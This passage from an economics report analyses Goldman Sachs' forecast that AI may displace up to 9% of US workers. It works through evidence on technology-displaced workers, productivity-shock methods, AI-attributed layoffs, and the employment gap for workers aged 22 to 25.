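The evidence that routine jobs declined because fewer people entered them is also weaker before the 2007–09 recession. Changes in entry rates explained only about 22% of the decline up to early 2007, and exits from the labor force explained another 12%. The later result may partly reflect the exceptionally slow recovery, which made it hard for anyone out of work to find a job.

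Technology plausibly causes layoffs in the occupations it affects most and reduces entry into routine work more widely. So far, the occupations exposed to AI show signs of reduced entry more than of layoffs. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not leaving their jobs any faster. If that continues, much of AI's effect will not show up in the layoff announcements that Goldman recommends watching.

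### Four decades of displaced workers

If firms rehire for different work, people who lose a job to technology should find it harder to get another than people who lose one for other reasons. Mei has tested this twice. He published the first test with his Goldman colleague Jessica Rindels in April 2026, using data on more than 20,000 people from two long-running government surveys. One survey followed people born in the 1950s and 1960s, and the other people born in the 1980s.

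For each decade since 1980, Mei and Rindels identified the occupations with the steepest declines due to technology, then followed the workers who lost jobs in them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the main results in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. These workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their real pay loss on starting it was more than 3% larger. Over the following ten years, their real earnings grew 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers, and nearly 10 points less than those of people who had never been displaced.

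The 5-point gap is the better measure of the harm from technology, because losing any job tends to lower a person's later pay. But the gap may also include other causes, because Mei and Rindels identified disrupted occupations, not the reason each person lost a job. They would group a typist whose employer went bankrupt for unrelated reasons with one whose employer bought word processors.

Pay fell partly because people moved into worse jobs. Mei told HR Grapevine (2026) that workers displaced by technology tended to move into "more routine occupations requiring fewer analytical and interpersonal skills", probably because technology had made their existing skills less valuable. Such a move could leave them vulnerable to further automation.

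Cortes and colleagues found a more mixed pattern among unemployed routine workers. Those from manual jobs who changed fields before the 2007–09 recession usually went into clerical work, which was also declining, or into low-paid services. Former clerical workers, who were more often women and had more education, increasingly moved up into jobs such as manager or financial analyst. Mei's average may therefore combine very different outcomes for people leaving factories and people leaving offices.

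Recessions widened the gap in job-search time between technology-displaced workers and other displaced workers by about three weeks. The gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labor force each grew by 5 percentage points. A general shortage of jobs should lengthen every displaced worker's search, so a wider gap suggests that firms had less use for the skills of people from disrupted occupations, which fits the evidence from adverts. The comparison covers only what happened to workers after they were displaced, so it does not show that firms displaced more people in recessions.

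Earnings losses over ten years were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers as for other people displaced by technology. Mei and Rindels attribute younger workers' smaller losses to their readiness to change occupations and learn new skills. But compared with people who had not been displaced, those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 accumulated less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at a given age.

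Workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Mei and Rindels found that retrained workers tended to move up into jobs that technology complements, Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*. However, people who enroll may be more motivated or have more savings than those who don't, so some would probably have done better anyway.

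### Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

In his second note, on 29 October 2026, Mei asked the same question about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Mei used a biennial supplement to the Current Population Survey on jobs people had lost involuntarily in the previous three years. Mei analyzed more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025.

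People who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 spent roughly one more month looking for work than other displaced workers did, the same gap as in the April note. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. Mei described the effects as "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier waves of technology.

The job market had become harder for displaced workers in general. Among people who lost a full-time job they had held for at least three years and then found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. Mei's comparison with other displaced workers partly accounts for this. But workers in AI-exposed jobs did not necessarily lose them because of AI. A programmer laid off because the company had hired too many people would also be in the exposed group, and a slump in technology hiring could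 lengthen that programmer's search.

The one-year figure is particularly uncertain. The latest survey recorded whether people were working in January 2026, so only people who lost their jobs around the beginning of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The 10-point gap must therefore depend on a small group of people or on a statistical projection. The economy was also growing throughout the period, so the results can't show whether a recession would widen the gap, as past recessions did.

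Older workers again had more difficulty. Workers aged 35 or older who were displaced from AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work. For younger workers, the difference was about three weeks. Younger workers also went through fewer temporary jobs. Mei called this "an encouraging sign", given fears that AI would hurt recent graduates most.

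That encouragement applies only to young people who already had jobs. The Stanford economists who found a gap in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 attribute it mainly to reduced hiring, and Cortes and colleagues found that entry to routine jobs fell most among the young. Surveys of displaced workers leave out graduates who are still looking for a first job, however long they have searched.

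## How Goldman gets from productivity growth to one in 11 workers

Briggs reached 9% of workers, or about one in 11, by multiplying Goldman's forecast of a 15% rise in productivity by a historical ratio. From past data, he estimated that up to 0.6% of workers lost their jobs for each 1% that technology added to productivity, and 15 times 0.6 is 9. The ratio comes from two statistical models, one of the whole economy and one that compares industries.

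### Productivity shocks

Productivity (output per hour of work) rises and falls for reasons unrelated to technology. When orders increase, a factory runs its machines for longer and its staff work faster, so output per hour rises. In a slump, the factory keeps some people it doesn't fully need, so output per hour falls. An economist who compared raw productivity with employment would often see them rise together, and could wrongly conclude that new technology creates jobs straight away.

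Economists therefore remove these ordinary ups and downs first. What remains is a productivity shock, an unexpected change in how much the same workers and machines can produce. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, describe one of the main methods. They start with total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that growth in labor and capital can't explain. They then subtract changes in utilization, which means how hard people work and how long machines run. Leaving out some smaller corrections:

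technology growth = TFP growth − utilization growth

Nobody records effort, so Basu and colleagues infer it from working hours. A firm short of labor tends to lengthen the working week and speed up the work at the same time.

The correction can turn measured growth into a decline. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a page of quarterly estimates that uses this adjustment, shows unadjusted TFP growing by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026. But utilization grew by about 1.5%, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%.

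With corrected figures, Basu and colleagues found that better technology reduces hours worked within the year. Hours recover after a lag of up to two years, and output rises strongly. They favor the explanation that firms are slow to change prices. A furniture maker that learns to make chairs with less labor needs fewer hours of work until it cuts its prices and sells more chairs. Basu and colleagues cite a study of Italian firms in which only those that were slow to change prices cut back on labor.

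Zhao reports that Briggs's industry model uses utilization-adjusted TFP, but doesn't say how the economy-wide model identifies its shocks. One well-known alternative, from the economist Jordi Galí, assumes that only technology can change labor productivity permanently. It usually also shows hours falling after technology improves. However, some economists who entered hours per person as a level instead of a growth rate found that technology raised hours immediately, so the direction of the effect can depend on a technical choice. Basu and colleagues considered the finding that hours rose fragile, and noted that four very different methods all showed hours falling at first.

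### From 1% to 15%

The table shows what Briggs found for each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth.

| | Whole economy | Across industries |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate at its peak | up 0.3 to 0.4 points | up 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Cumulative job loss | up 0.5 to 0.6 points | up about 0.6 points |
| Hiring | down about 0.2 points | down about 0.2 points |

In the economy-wide model, the effect on unemployment fades after about two years. Job loss is larger than the rise in unemployment because some displaced people soon find work and others stop looking.

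The two models produce closely matching results, but they don't independently confirm each other, because industries add up to the economy and both models probably cover many of the same technologies and recessions. *The ins and outs of unemployment* (Canova, López-Salido and Michelacci, 2013) provides outside support. It attributes the initial rise in unemployment after a technology shock to job separations, and the later path of unemployment to how quickly people find jobs.

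Multiplying by 15 gives Goldman's headline figures.

| | Per 1% of productivity | For 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss, lower estimate | 0.5 points | 7.5% |
| Job loss, upper estimate | 0.6 points | 9% |
| Slower hiring | 0.2 points | 3% |

The 9% is therefore the top of a range, which is why Briggs wrote "up to". The lower estimate would mean about 12.5 million workers instead of 15 million. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) gives the ratio as about half a point, which is too low to produce the 15 million that the article also reports.

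The 9% and 3% add up to a 12% total of temporary job losses, not a 12% drop in employment at the end of the transition. Goldman expects output to grow and firms to hire again, so most of these losses should be over before the last ones begin. If productivity rose by 15% and output did not grow at all, employers would need 13% fewer workers (1 − 1/1.15). A lasting 12% loss would therefore require output to stay almost flat for a decade.

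The fading of unemployment is only partial evidence that this happens. Unemployment also returns to normal if displaced workers give up looking for jobs.

### Why 9% displaced does not mean 9% unemployed

A 15% productivity gain spread evenly over ten years is 1.5% a year. If each 1% gain raises unemployment by 0.4 percentage points, each year's gain adds 0.6 points. This example assumes that half of that effect remains after one year and none after two.

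| Year | From this year's gain | From last year's gain | Total rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | none | 0.6 points |
| 2 to 10 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 11 | none | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 12 | none | none | none |

The peak of 0.9 points fits Briggs's statement that the rise would stay below one point, but the peak would be 1.2 points if the full effect lasted two years before vanishing.

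On the podcast, Briggs described a rise of under one point "in any given year", which, taken literally, could add up to almost ten points over the decade. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), which relays a report on the financial site Seeking Alpha, gives a stricter limit. It puts the peak effect at under one point if the losses are spread over ten years and most workers find new jobs within a year.

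A second calculation gives a similar result. Displacing 9% of workers over ten years means displacing an average of 0.9% a year. About 0.45% of workers would be unemployed because of AI at any time if each displaced worker took six months to find a job, or 0.9% if each took a year. The extra month of searching that Mei found among people from AI-exposed jobs would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

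### A faster transition, or one in a recession

Both calculations depend on the ten-year period. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), a podcast episode recorded that July, Briggs estimated that displacing 7% of workers would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point if it took 10 to 15 years, and by 2 to 2.5 points if it took one to three. If the effect scales proportionally, displacing 9% in one to three years would add roughly 2.6 to 3.2 points.

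The January 2026 note had similar scenarios. According to AEI, Goldman put the peak rise at a little over half a point if adoption took about a decade, and at 1.2 points if adoption was faster or if AI displaced more labor than past technologies had. If both happened, the rise would be 2.4 points, or about four million people.

The October note also accounted for the state of the economy. In the industry model, a 1% productivity gain raised unemployment by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when the overall unemployment rate was already rising, which brings the total effect to 0.4 to 0.6 points. The next table applies this total to transitions of different lengths, counting only the effect of one year's gain.

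| Productivity gain in the year | Main estimate | When unemployment is already rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (a ten-year transition) | 0.45 to 0.6 points | 0.6 to 0.9 points |
| 3% (a five-year transition) | 0.9 to 1.2 points | 1.2 to 1.8 points |
| 5% (a three-year transition) | 1.5 to 2 points | 2 to 3 points |

These increases would come on top of the unemployment that the recession itself caused, and gains from the year before would add to them.

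The speed of the transition matters much more here than the state of the economy. Shortening the transition from ten years to three more than triples the effect, while a recession raises it by between a quarter and two thirds. The recession increase gives only modest support to the claim that most losses come in downturns. If unemployment rose in two years of a decade and productivity grew by the same amount every year, those two years would account for 20% of the time and, using the middle of each range, about 26% of the total effect.

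For most of the losses to fall in downturns, firms would also have to automate much more during them. In July 2025, three months before Mericle and Mei wrote about recessions, Briggs gave a reason they might. He said companies trimming labor costs in a slowdown often target routine occupations they expect to automate over the next several years anyway. If so, some jobs disappear before the technology arrives, and a model that estimates the job losses following a productivity gain would miss some of these cuts.

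The extra 0.1 to 0.2 points are also hard to interpret because they measure unemployment, which rises when firms displace more people or when displaced people take longer to find work. Mei and Rindels found that recessions lengthen the search, especially for people displaced by technology. Briggs's result for the 25 disrupted occupations avoids this problem because it is based on job counts, though it has other problems.

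### How 6% to 7% became 9%

Goldman's estimate rose by more than a third in less than a year, while the assumed productivity gain stayed at 15%.

| Date | Workers displaced | Expected rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6% to 7%, with a range of 3% to 14% | 0.5 points |
| March 2026 | 6% to 7% | 0.6 points |
| June 2026 | about 9% | less than 1 point |
| October 2026 | up to 9%, plus 3% from slower hiring | not in the press accounts |

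In numbers of people, the estimate went from roughly 11 million, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, to 15 million.

Goldman changed its method. According to PYMNTS, the earlier estimate measured the stock of unemployed workers, and the new one measures the flow of workers out of their jobs. Suppose one person loses a job every month and each takes four months to find another. At any time four people are unemployed, but over a year 12 have lost their jobs. The flow is the better measure of displacement as Briggs uses the word, because someone who finds work quickly has still lost a job. Measuring the flow also produces a larger number, even if what AI can do and how firms behave stay the same.

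The stock method doesn't fully explain the old figure of 6% to 7%. In August 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that unemployment rises 0.3 points for each 1% of productivity growth, so 15% growth would give 4.5%. Reaching 6% to 7% would require a rise of 0.4 to 0.47 points for each 1%.

The earlier figure seems to have begun as a judgment about occupations, whereas the 9% comes from the historical ratio. Briggs said in July 2025 that Goldman's productivity forecasts had "always assumed" displacement of 6% to 7%, and that a new estimate was close to that. That range also matches the 7% of workers in the 2023 note, which came from exposure scores.

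The new estimate of 9% is also well within Goldman's original range of 3% to 14%. The increase from 6% is smaller than the uncertainty Briggs and Dong had already acknowledged.

### Problems with the calculation

Goldman's estimate of the share of workers displaced is proportional to the 15% productivity gain. If AI raised productivity by only 5%, 3% of workers would be displaced, and a 30% gain would displace 18%. The San Francisco Fed's adjusted series shows no surge in technology up to mid-2026, but the series is noisy and Goldman expects most of the gain later. The forecast also leaves out AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Briggs thought in 2025 that such AI would raise productivity much more and could replace more workers.

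The 15% may also not match the productivity measure in the industry model. It is a forecast of labor productivity, while the model uses TFP. In standard growth theory, a 1% gain in TFP eventually raises labor productivity by about 1.5%, because firms respond by adding capital. A 15% rise in labor productivity would therefore need only a 10% rise in TFP, and multiplying that by 0.6 gives 6%, not 9%. If Briggs did not convert the labor productivity forecast to TFP, the industry model supports a lower figure than the economy-wide model does, since Zhao describes the latter in terms of labor productivity.

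Scaling Briggs's ratios linearly is easier to defend for a slow transition than for a fast one, because a gain of 1.5% a year is not far from the 1% the ratios describe, while 5% a year would be a much larger shock. Even the slow transition would be unusually long. Basu and colleagues found that past technology shocks did not tend to follow one another, so history has few examples of ten years of strong gains in a row.

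A long run of productivity gains might do less harm than the ratio implies. In Basu and colleagues' account, technology reduces employment at first partly because central banks notice it late and don't cut interest rates in time. Central banks might respond sooner to a trend that is already widely discussed. But firms that expect AI to keep improving may stop hiring before they have any productivity gains, and if many people are looking for work at once, they could take longer to find it.

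The ratio may also differ between technologies. Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2013), in *Sector-Specific Technical Change*, found that better ways of making investment goods, such as machinery, sharply reduced hours worked, while better ways of making consumer goods generally increased them. *The ins and outs of unemployment* reports nearly the opposite result for investment goods. It found that technology specific to them expanded employment, while technology that improved production across the economy raised unemployment. AI might fit all of these categories, since it makes software, which firms buy as an investment, cheaper to write and customer service cheaper to provide. Because these findings differ so much, a single ratio for all technology is a rough average at best.

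Cause and effect could even run the other way. Basu and colleagues mention that recessions can raise productivity by driving out weak firms, as Schumpeter described. The recession would then have caused both the productivity growth and the job losses. This possibility is a particular problem for Briggs because he is trying to show that recessions change the effect of technology.

Few technologies have changed the whole economy. He named the electrification of factories in the early 1900s as probably the best comparison, and computers and the internet as the other. He said in 2025 that with so few cases, economists should be "fairly humble" about extrapolating. A year later he compared the displacement of 9% of workers to what happened in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Those years included a boom and the 2001 recession, so they are a precedent for the size of the shock but not for a smooth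 transition.

The calculation does not use occupations, so it does not identify who the 15 million workers are. It would give the same answer if they were all clerks or all lawyers. Nothing in the two models supports the assumption that they all hold routine jobs, and the exposure scores contradict it. If they did, and routine jobs still made up 42% of employment as in 2017, about one routine worker in five would be displaced.

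The 25 occupations shrank at a pace that would eliminate about 44% of an occupation's jobs in a decade. At that pace, AI would have to hit occupations that employ about a fifth of all workers to displace 9% of them. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank by at least 30% a decade had held only about 7% of jobs. So either AI would disrupt far more occupations than computers did in those years, or many of the 15 million displaced workers would lose jobs in occupations that shrink only slightly or continue to grow.

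### Acemoglu's and McKinsey's forecasts

Two other forecasts measure different things from Goldman's, though they sound comparable. Lichtenberg reports that the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, projects that 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The midpoint is about 7% of current employees.

| | What it counts | Period | Share of workers |
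|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs | People who lose their current jobs | About ten years | Up to 9% |
| McKinsey | People who may need to change occupation | To 2035 | About 4% to 10% |
| Acemoglu | Jobs lost minus jobs created | Five years | Less than 2% to 4% |

Briggs's and McKinsey's totals cover overlapping but different groups of workers, so neither confirms the other. Briggs's total includes a billing clerk who loses her job and becomes a billing clerk at another company, while McKinsey's leaves her out. A clerk who retrains as a nurse before her employer buys any software could count in McKinsey's total but not in Briggs's.

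Acemoglu's percentage is the smallest, but it is in one respect the most pessimistic because he expects a loss even after subtracting new jobs. Under Briggs's forecast, AI would displace about 4.5% of workers in the first five years, assuming an even pace. If net losses reached 2% by then, new jobs would have offset only a little more than half of the displacement.

Briggs expects new jobs to eventually make up for all the lost ones. He said on Goldman Sachs's podcast that creating jobs 5% faster would be enough. Roughly 30 million jobs are created each year, so a 5% increase would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years, which would cover the losses. He also said that technology had driven about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years.

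Acemoglu, on the same podcast, accepted that new kinds of work had driven much of past job growth but denied that job creation must always match job destruction. He said creation exceeded destruction from the 1950s to the early 1970s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, when employment and wages suffered among men without college degrees. His forecast of limited losses requires only that this shortfall continue, this time with office jobs disappearing. He expected larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies kept investing more in replacing workers than in making them more productive.

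## What payrolls and layoffs have shown since 2023

If AI displaced 9% of US workers evenly over ten years, about 1.5 million people a year would lose their jobs to it. The United States has had no recession since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so employment figures since then can show only AI's effect on jobs in a growing economy. Briggs's argument implies that this effect should be fairly small. Layoffs have indeed been rare and total employment has held up, but employment in customer service and several kinds of clerical work has shrunk.

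### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Their count appeared in the 1 December 2026 edition of Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so if that month was typical, layoffs attributed to AI make up roughly 0.3% of the total.

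Dong and Briggs count only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. This excludes cuts made by freezing hiring, dropping vacancies before advertising them, or not replacing people who leave. Those are serious omissions, because Cortes and colleagues found that routine employment declined in the past mainly because fewer people entered routine jobs.

The count can also be too high. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out in a review of the research that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, not to replace them with it. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for some jobs was going to AI whether or not it was doing the work.

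Challenger's firm, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. The number of cuts that employers attribute to AI has risen and fallen sharply.

| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

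The May figure was a record, and October's was the lowest of the year. Firms' use of AI grew over those months, so a loss of interest in it can't explain the fall. A few big announcements probably dominate the monthly totals. According to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. That month, Procter & Gamble, a consumer products company based in Ohio, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It named AI among the reasons, so the company may account for much of the November rebound.

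Procter & Gamble's plan is unusual because it covers product supply, the making and shipping of goods, much of which is routine manual work with low exposure scores. The planned pace is close to the average for Goldman's 25 disrupted occupations, a quarter of jobs in five years. But Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that announced cuts don't always become actual job losses.

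Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most in any month on record. The previous record, 5,459, was set in November 2008, during a recession. Insurers employ many claims clerks, whom Goldman ranks among the workers AI is most likely to replace, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. One month's announcements in one industry are weak evidence, but they are an example of an industry announcing recession-sized cuts without a recession.

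Between January and November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Cuts for all other reasons fell by about half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. Around half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025. Some of the increase in AI-attributed cuts may come from relabeling, if employers now attribute to AI cuts they would once have called "restructuring".

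Even at the 2026 rate, employers would attribute only about 155,000 cuts to AI in a full year, a tenth of the 1.5 million that Briggs's forecast implies. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, rejects the idea of mass replacement by AI because labor data show no sign of it.

One reason may be that most workplaces don't use AI yet. The December tracker, citing a Census Bureau survey, puts the share of US establishments that do at 25.0%, and another edition put it at 19.5% in late May. Firms had expected the share to reach only 22.7% by now, and they expect 28.2% in another six months. In computing and publishing, it is above 60%. These percentages count every establishment equally, regardless of size. Large establishments use AI more, so probably more than a quarter of workers are at a workplace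 that uses it.

Dong and Briggs found weak employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that used AI more also had slower payroll growth and higher unemployment. The relationship is statistically significant, but technology companies adopted AI early and also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the aftermath of that hiring may explain part of it.

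### Goldman's monthly estimates of net job loss

Goldman's economists also estimate AI's effect on total payrolls, which reflects hiring as well as layoffs. In April 2026 they estimated that AI had reduced payrolls by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. That figure is net of about 9,000 jobs a month gained in occupations where AI makes workers more productive, so substitution alone must have removed about 25,000 a month.

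At the end of May, the bank's estimate of the net loss fell to about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributes the change to data center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. The April estimate had not fully counted those jobs. If the May estimate includes all 9,000, the rest of the economy was losing about 20,000 jobs a month, more than in April. The lower estimate would then reflect demand for workers such as electricians rather than any improvement for office workers.

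In December, Lichtenberg still cited the 11,000 figure. By then, Dong and Briggs estimated that construction linked to data centers employed 319,000 more people than expected from the normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in late May, a gain of about 18,000 a month. If losses elsewhere had stayed at 20,000 a month, AI's net effect on the number of jobs would now be close to zero.

These figures cannot be compared directly with Briggs's 9%, because they are net of jobs gained and his forecast is not. Many workers can be displaced even when the net effect is zero, particularly when the lost jobs are in call centers and the new ones are on building sites.

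### Customer service and clerical jobs

The US government counts employment by occupation every May. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations where it thought it was reasonable to expect an effect from AI. Together they had about 10 million jobs. Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* compares the counts for May 2024 and May 2025.

| Occupation | Change in jobs | Percentage change |
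|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −130,180 | −4.8% |
| Secretaries, except medical, legal and executive | −31,030 | −1.8% |
| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (non-technical) | −28,670 | −2.3% |
| All 18 occupations | | −0.2% |
| All US jobs | | +0.8% |

All three occupations in the table count as routine under the usual classification, and all three shrank while total employment grew. This is the most direct evidence that routine jobs can disappear without a recession.

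Customer service is the clearest case. Before ChatGPT, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected that these jobs would decline by 2% over a decade, but they fell by more than twice that in one year. At that pace, the occupation would lose 22% of its jobs over five years, close to the average of 25% in Goldman's historical sample. The number of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell by more than that average, dropping 26.2% between May 2022 and May 2025.

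The decline in secretarial jobs is weaker evidence of AI displacement. The group of office jobs that Deming and colleagues tracked, which includes secretaries and typists, shrank as a share of US employment by an average of nearly 3% a year between 1990 and 2024. In the year to May 2025, general secretaries' share of all jobs fell by about 2.6%. The two groups are not identical, but there is no sign that AI has sped up a decline that began with the personal computer.

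Employment of medical secretaries grew, while employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%, for the second year in a row. For the total to have fallen by only 0.2%, medical secretaries must have gained more than 100,000 jobs. Much of their work resembles that of other secretaries, and AI could presumably help with it just as well, but the healthcare industry is growing fast enough to need more of them despite their high exposure score.

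Goldman's August 2026 study found that employment in call centers was 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had also fallen well below trend. These fields employ mostly non-routine workers, so the early shortfall, if AI caused it, extends beyond routine jobs.

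These figures measure shortfalls from trend rather than falls in employment. An industry that had grown by 5% a year and then stopped growing for three years would be about 14% below trend. The size of the shortfall also depends on which years are used to draw the trend, and call centers were unusually busy during the pandemic. Companies have also been moving telephone work to cheaper countries for decades. The similar pattern in three rich countries rules out a purely American cause, but all three could have lost work to the same places abroad.

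### Workers aged 22 to 25

Payroll records include workers' ages, which the government's occupational counts don't. The best-known study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the Stanford economists first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses anonymous records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

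The economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also rose, but by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now employ 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

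Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people leaving or losing their jobs. Cortes and colleagues found the same for routine jobs before 2012, when the drop in entry was also largest among the young. Employers seem to be shrinking exposed occupations by hiring less, which avoids severance pay and publicity. Layoff counts would therefore miss most of the decline.

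The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The economists identified these occupations using data from Anthropic, which classifies requests to its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where people mostly used AI as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

The economists also separated codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures contain, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge. This looks like an updated version of the old distinction between routine and non-routine work, except that a language model can do a task without explicit rules as long as people have written a lot about how to do it, as they have for programming and accounting as well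 as filing.

The economists give several good reasons not to treat the 19% gap as a measure of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference between the ADP and survey results mostly to education, health care and public administration in a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

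Other research is mixed. Using the Current Population Survey, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less for exposed workers than for others, while Kaymak (2026) at the Cleveland Fed found that it had risen more. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Tucker, based on government administrative records, that found less early-career hiring in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. This seems to support the Stanford result, but after statistical adjustments, some of the decline may have begun before the release.

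### Interest rates

The date matters because interest rates also rose in 2022. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising them in March, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage companies from expanding, and technology firms had more reason than most to stop because they had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap.

In a 2026 study summarized by Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job adverts declined more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release. They concluded that the timing fits rising interest rates better than the arrival of AI. Frank and colleagues reached similar results, also in 2026. Goldman's August study has the same timing problem, because it measures the slowdown in job openings from the second half of 2022, a period mostly before ChatGPT's release.

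Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This evidence isn't decisive, because the number of people in a job responds slowly to a change in hiring. A hypothetical occupation hires 25 people a year, all aged 22, and keeps them, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. In 2022 it cuts its yearly intake to 20 and leaves it there.

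| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hires | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |

After a single cut in hiring, the number of young workers falls for four years, because each smaller intake replaces a larger one that has turned 26. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, which shows that hiring had not recovered, though hiring may have stopped falling by then.

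The age pattern is open to a similar objection. A hiring freeze hits the youngest workers first, whatever its cause, because most of them have only just been hired or are still looking for work.

The Stanford economists have stronger replies. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. By November 2022, young people's employment in exposed jobs had also returned to roughly where it was before the pandemic, so the later decline was more than the end of a temporary boom. The difference between occupations where AI automates tasks and those where it assists is the hardest to explain by interest rates, because there is no obvious reason they would hurt only one of the two groups.

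Interest rates probably started the slowdown in hiring, and AI has probably helped prolong it. No one knows how much of the 19% each explains. The next year may provide a better test, because the Federal Reserve raised rates again in the autumn of 2026. If hiring of young people also weakens in occupations that are sensitive to interest rates but little exposed to AI, the case for blaming interest rates will be stronger.

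### Why layoffs have stayed low

The four-week average of new US claims for unemployment benefits fell to about 195,000 a week in early November 2026, the lowest on record according to Goldman, although many people had feared a wave of AI layoffs at the start of the year. Lichtenberg offers three explanations.

Goldman's explanation is that job losses from AI are delayed. Its economists describe the present job market as "low-hire, low-fire" and expect it to stay that way through 2027, with AI displacement growing in the years after that. This fits past business cycles, in which routine jobs held up during expansions and then failed to return after recessions. But layoffs would also be low if no large job losses were coming, so an expansion can neither confirm nor refute the explanation.

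Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change work slowly because it is what they call a normal technology. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect people to remain in control of AI and to spend a growing part of their jobs exercising that control. Narayanan expects AI to take over more of the core task while people do more of the checking and supervising around it. He compares AI to the crane, which ended the carrying of steel by hand but not the building of skyscrapers.

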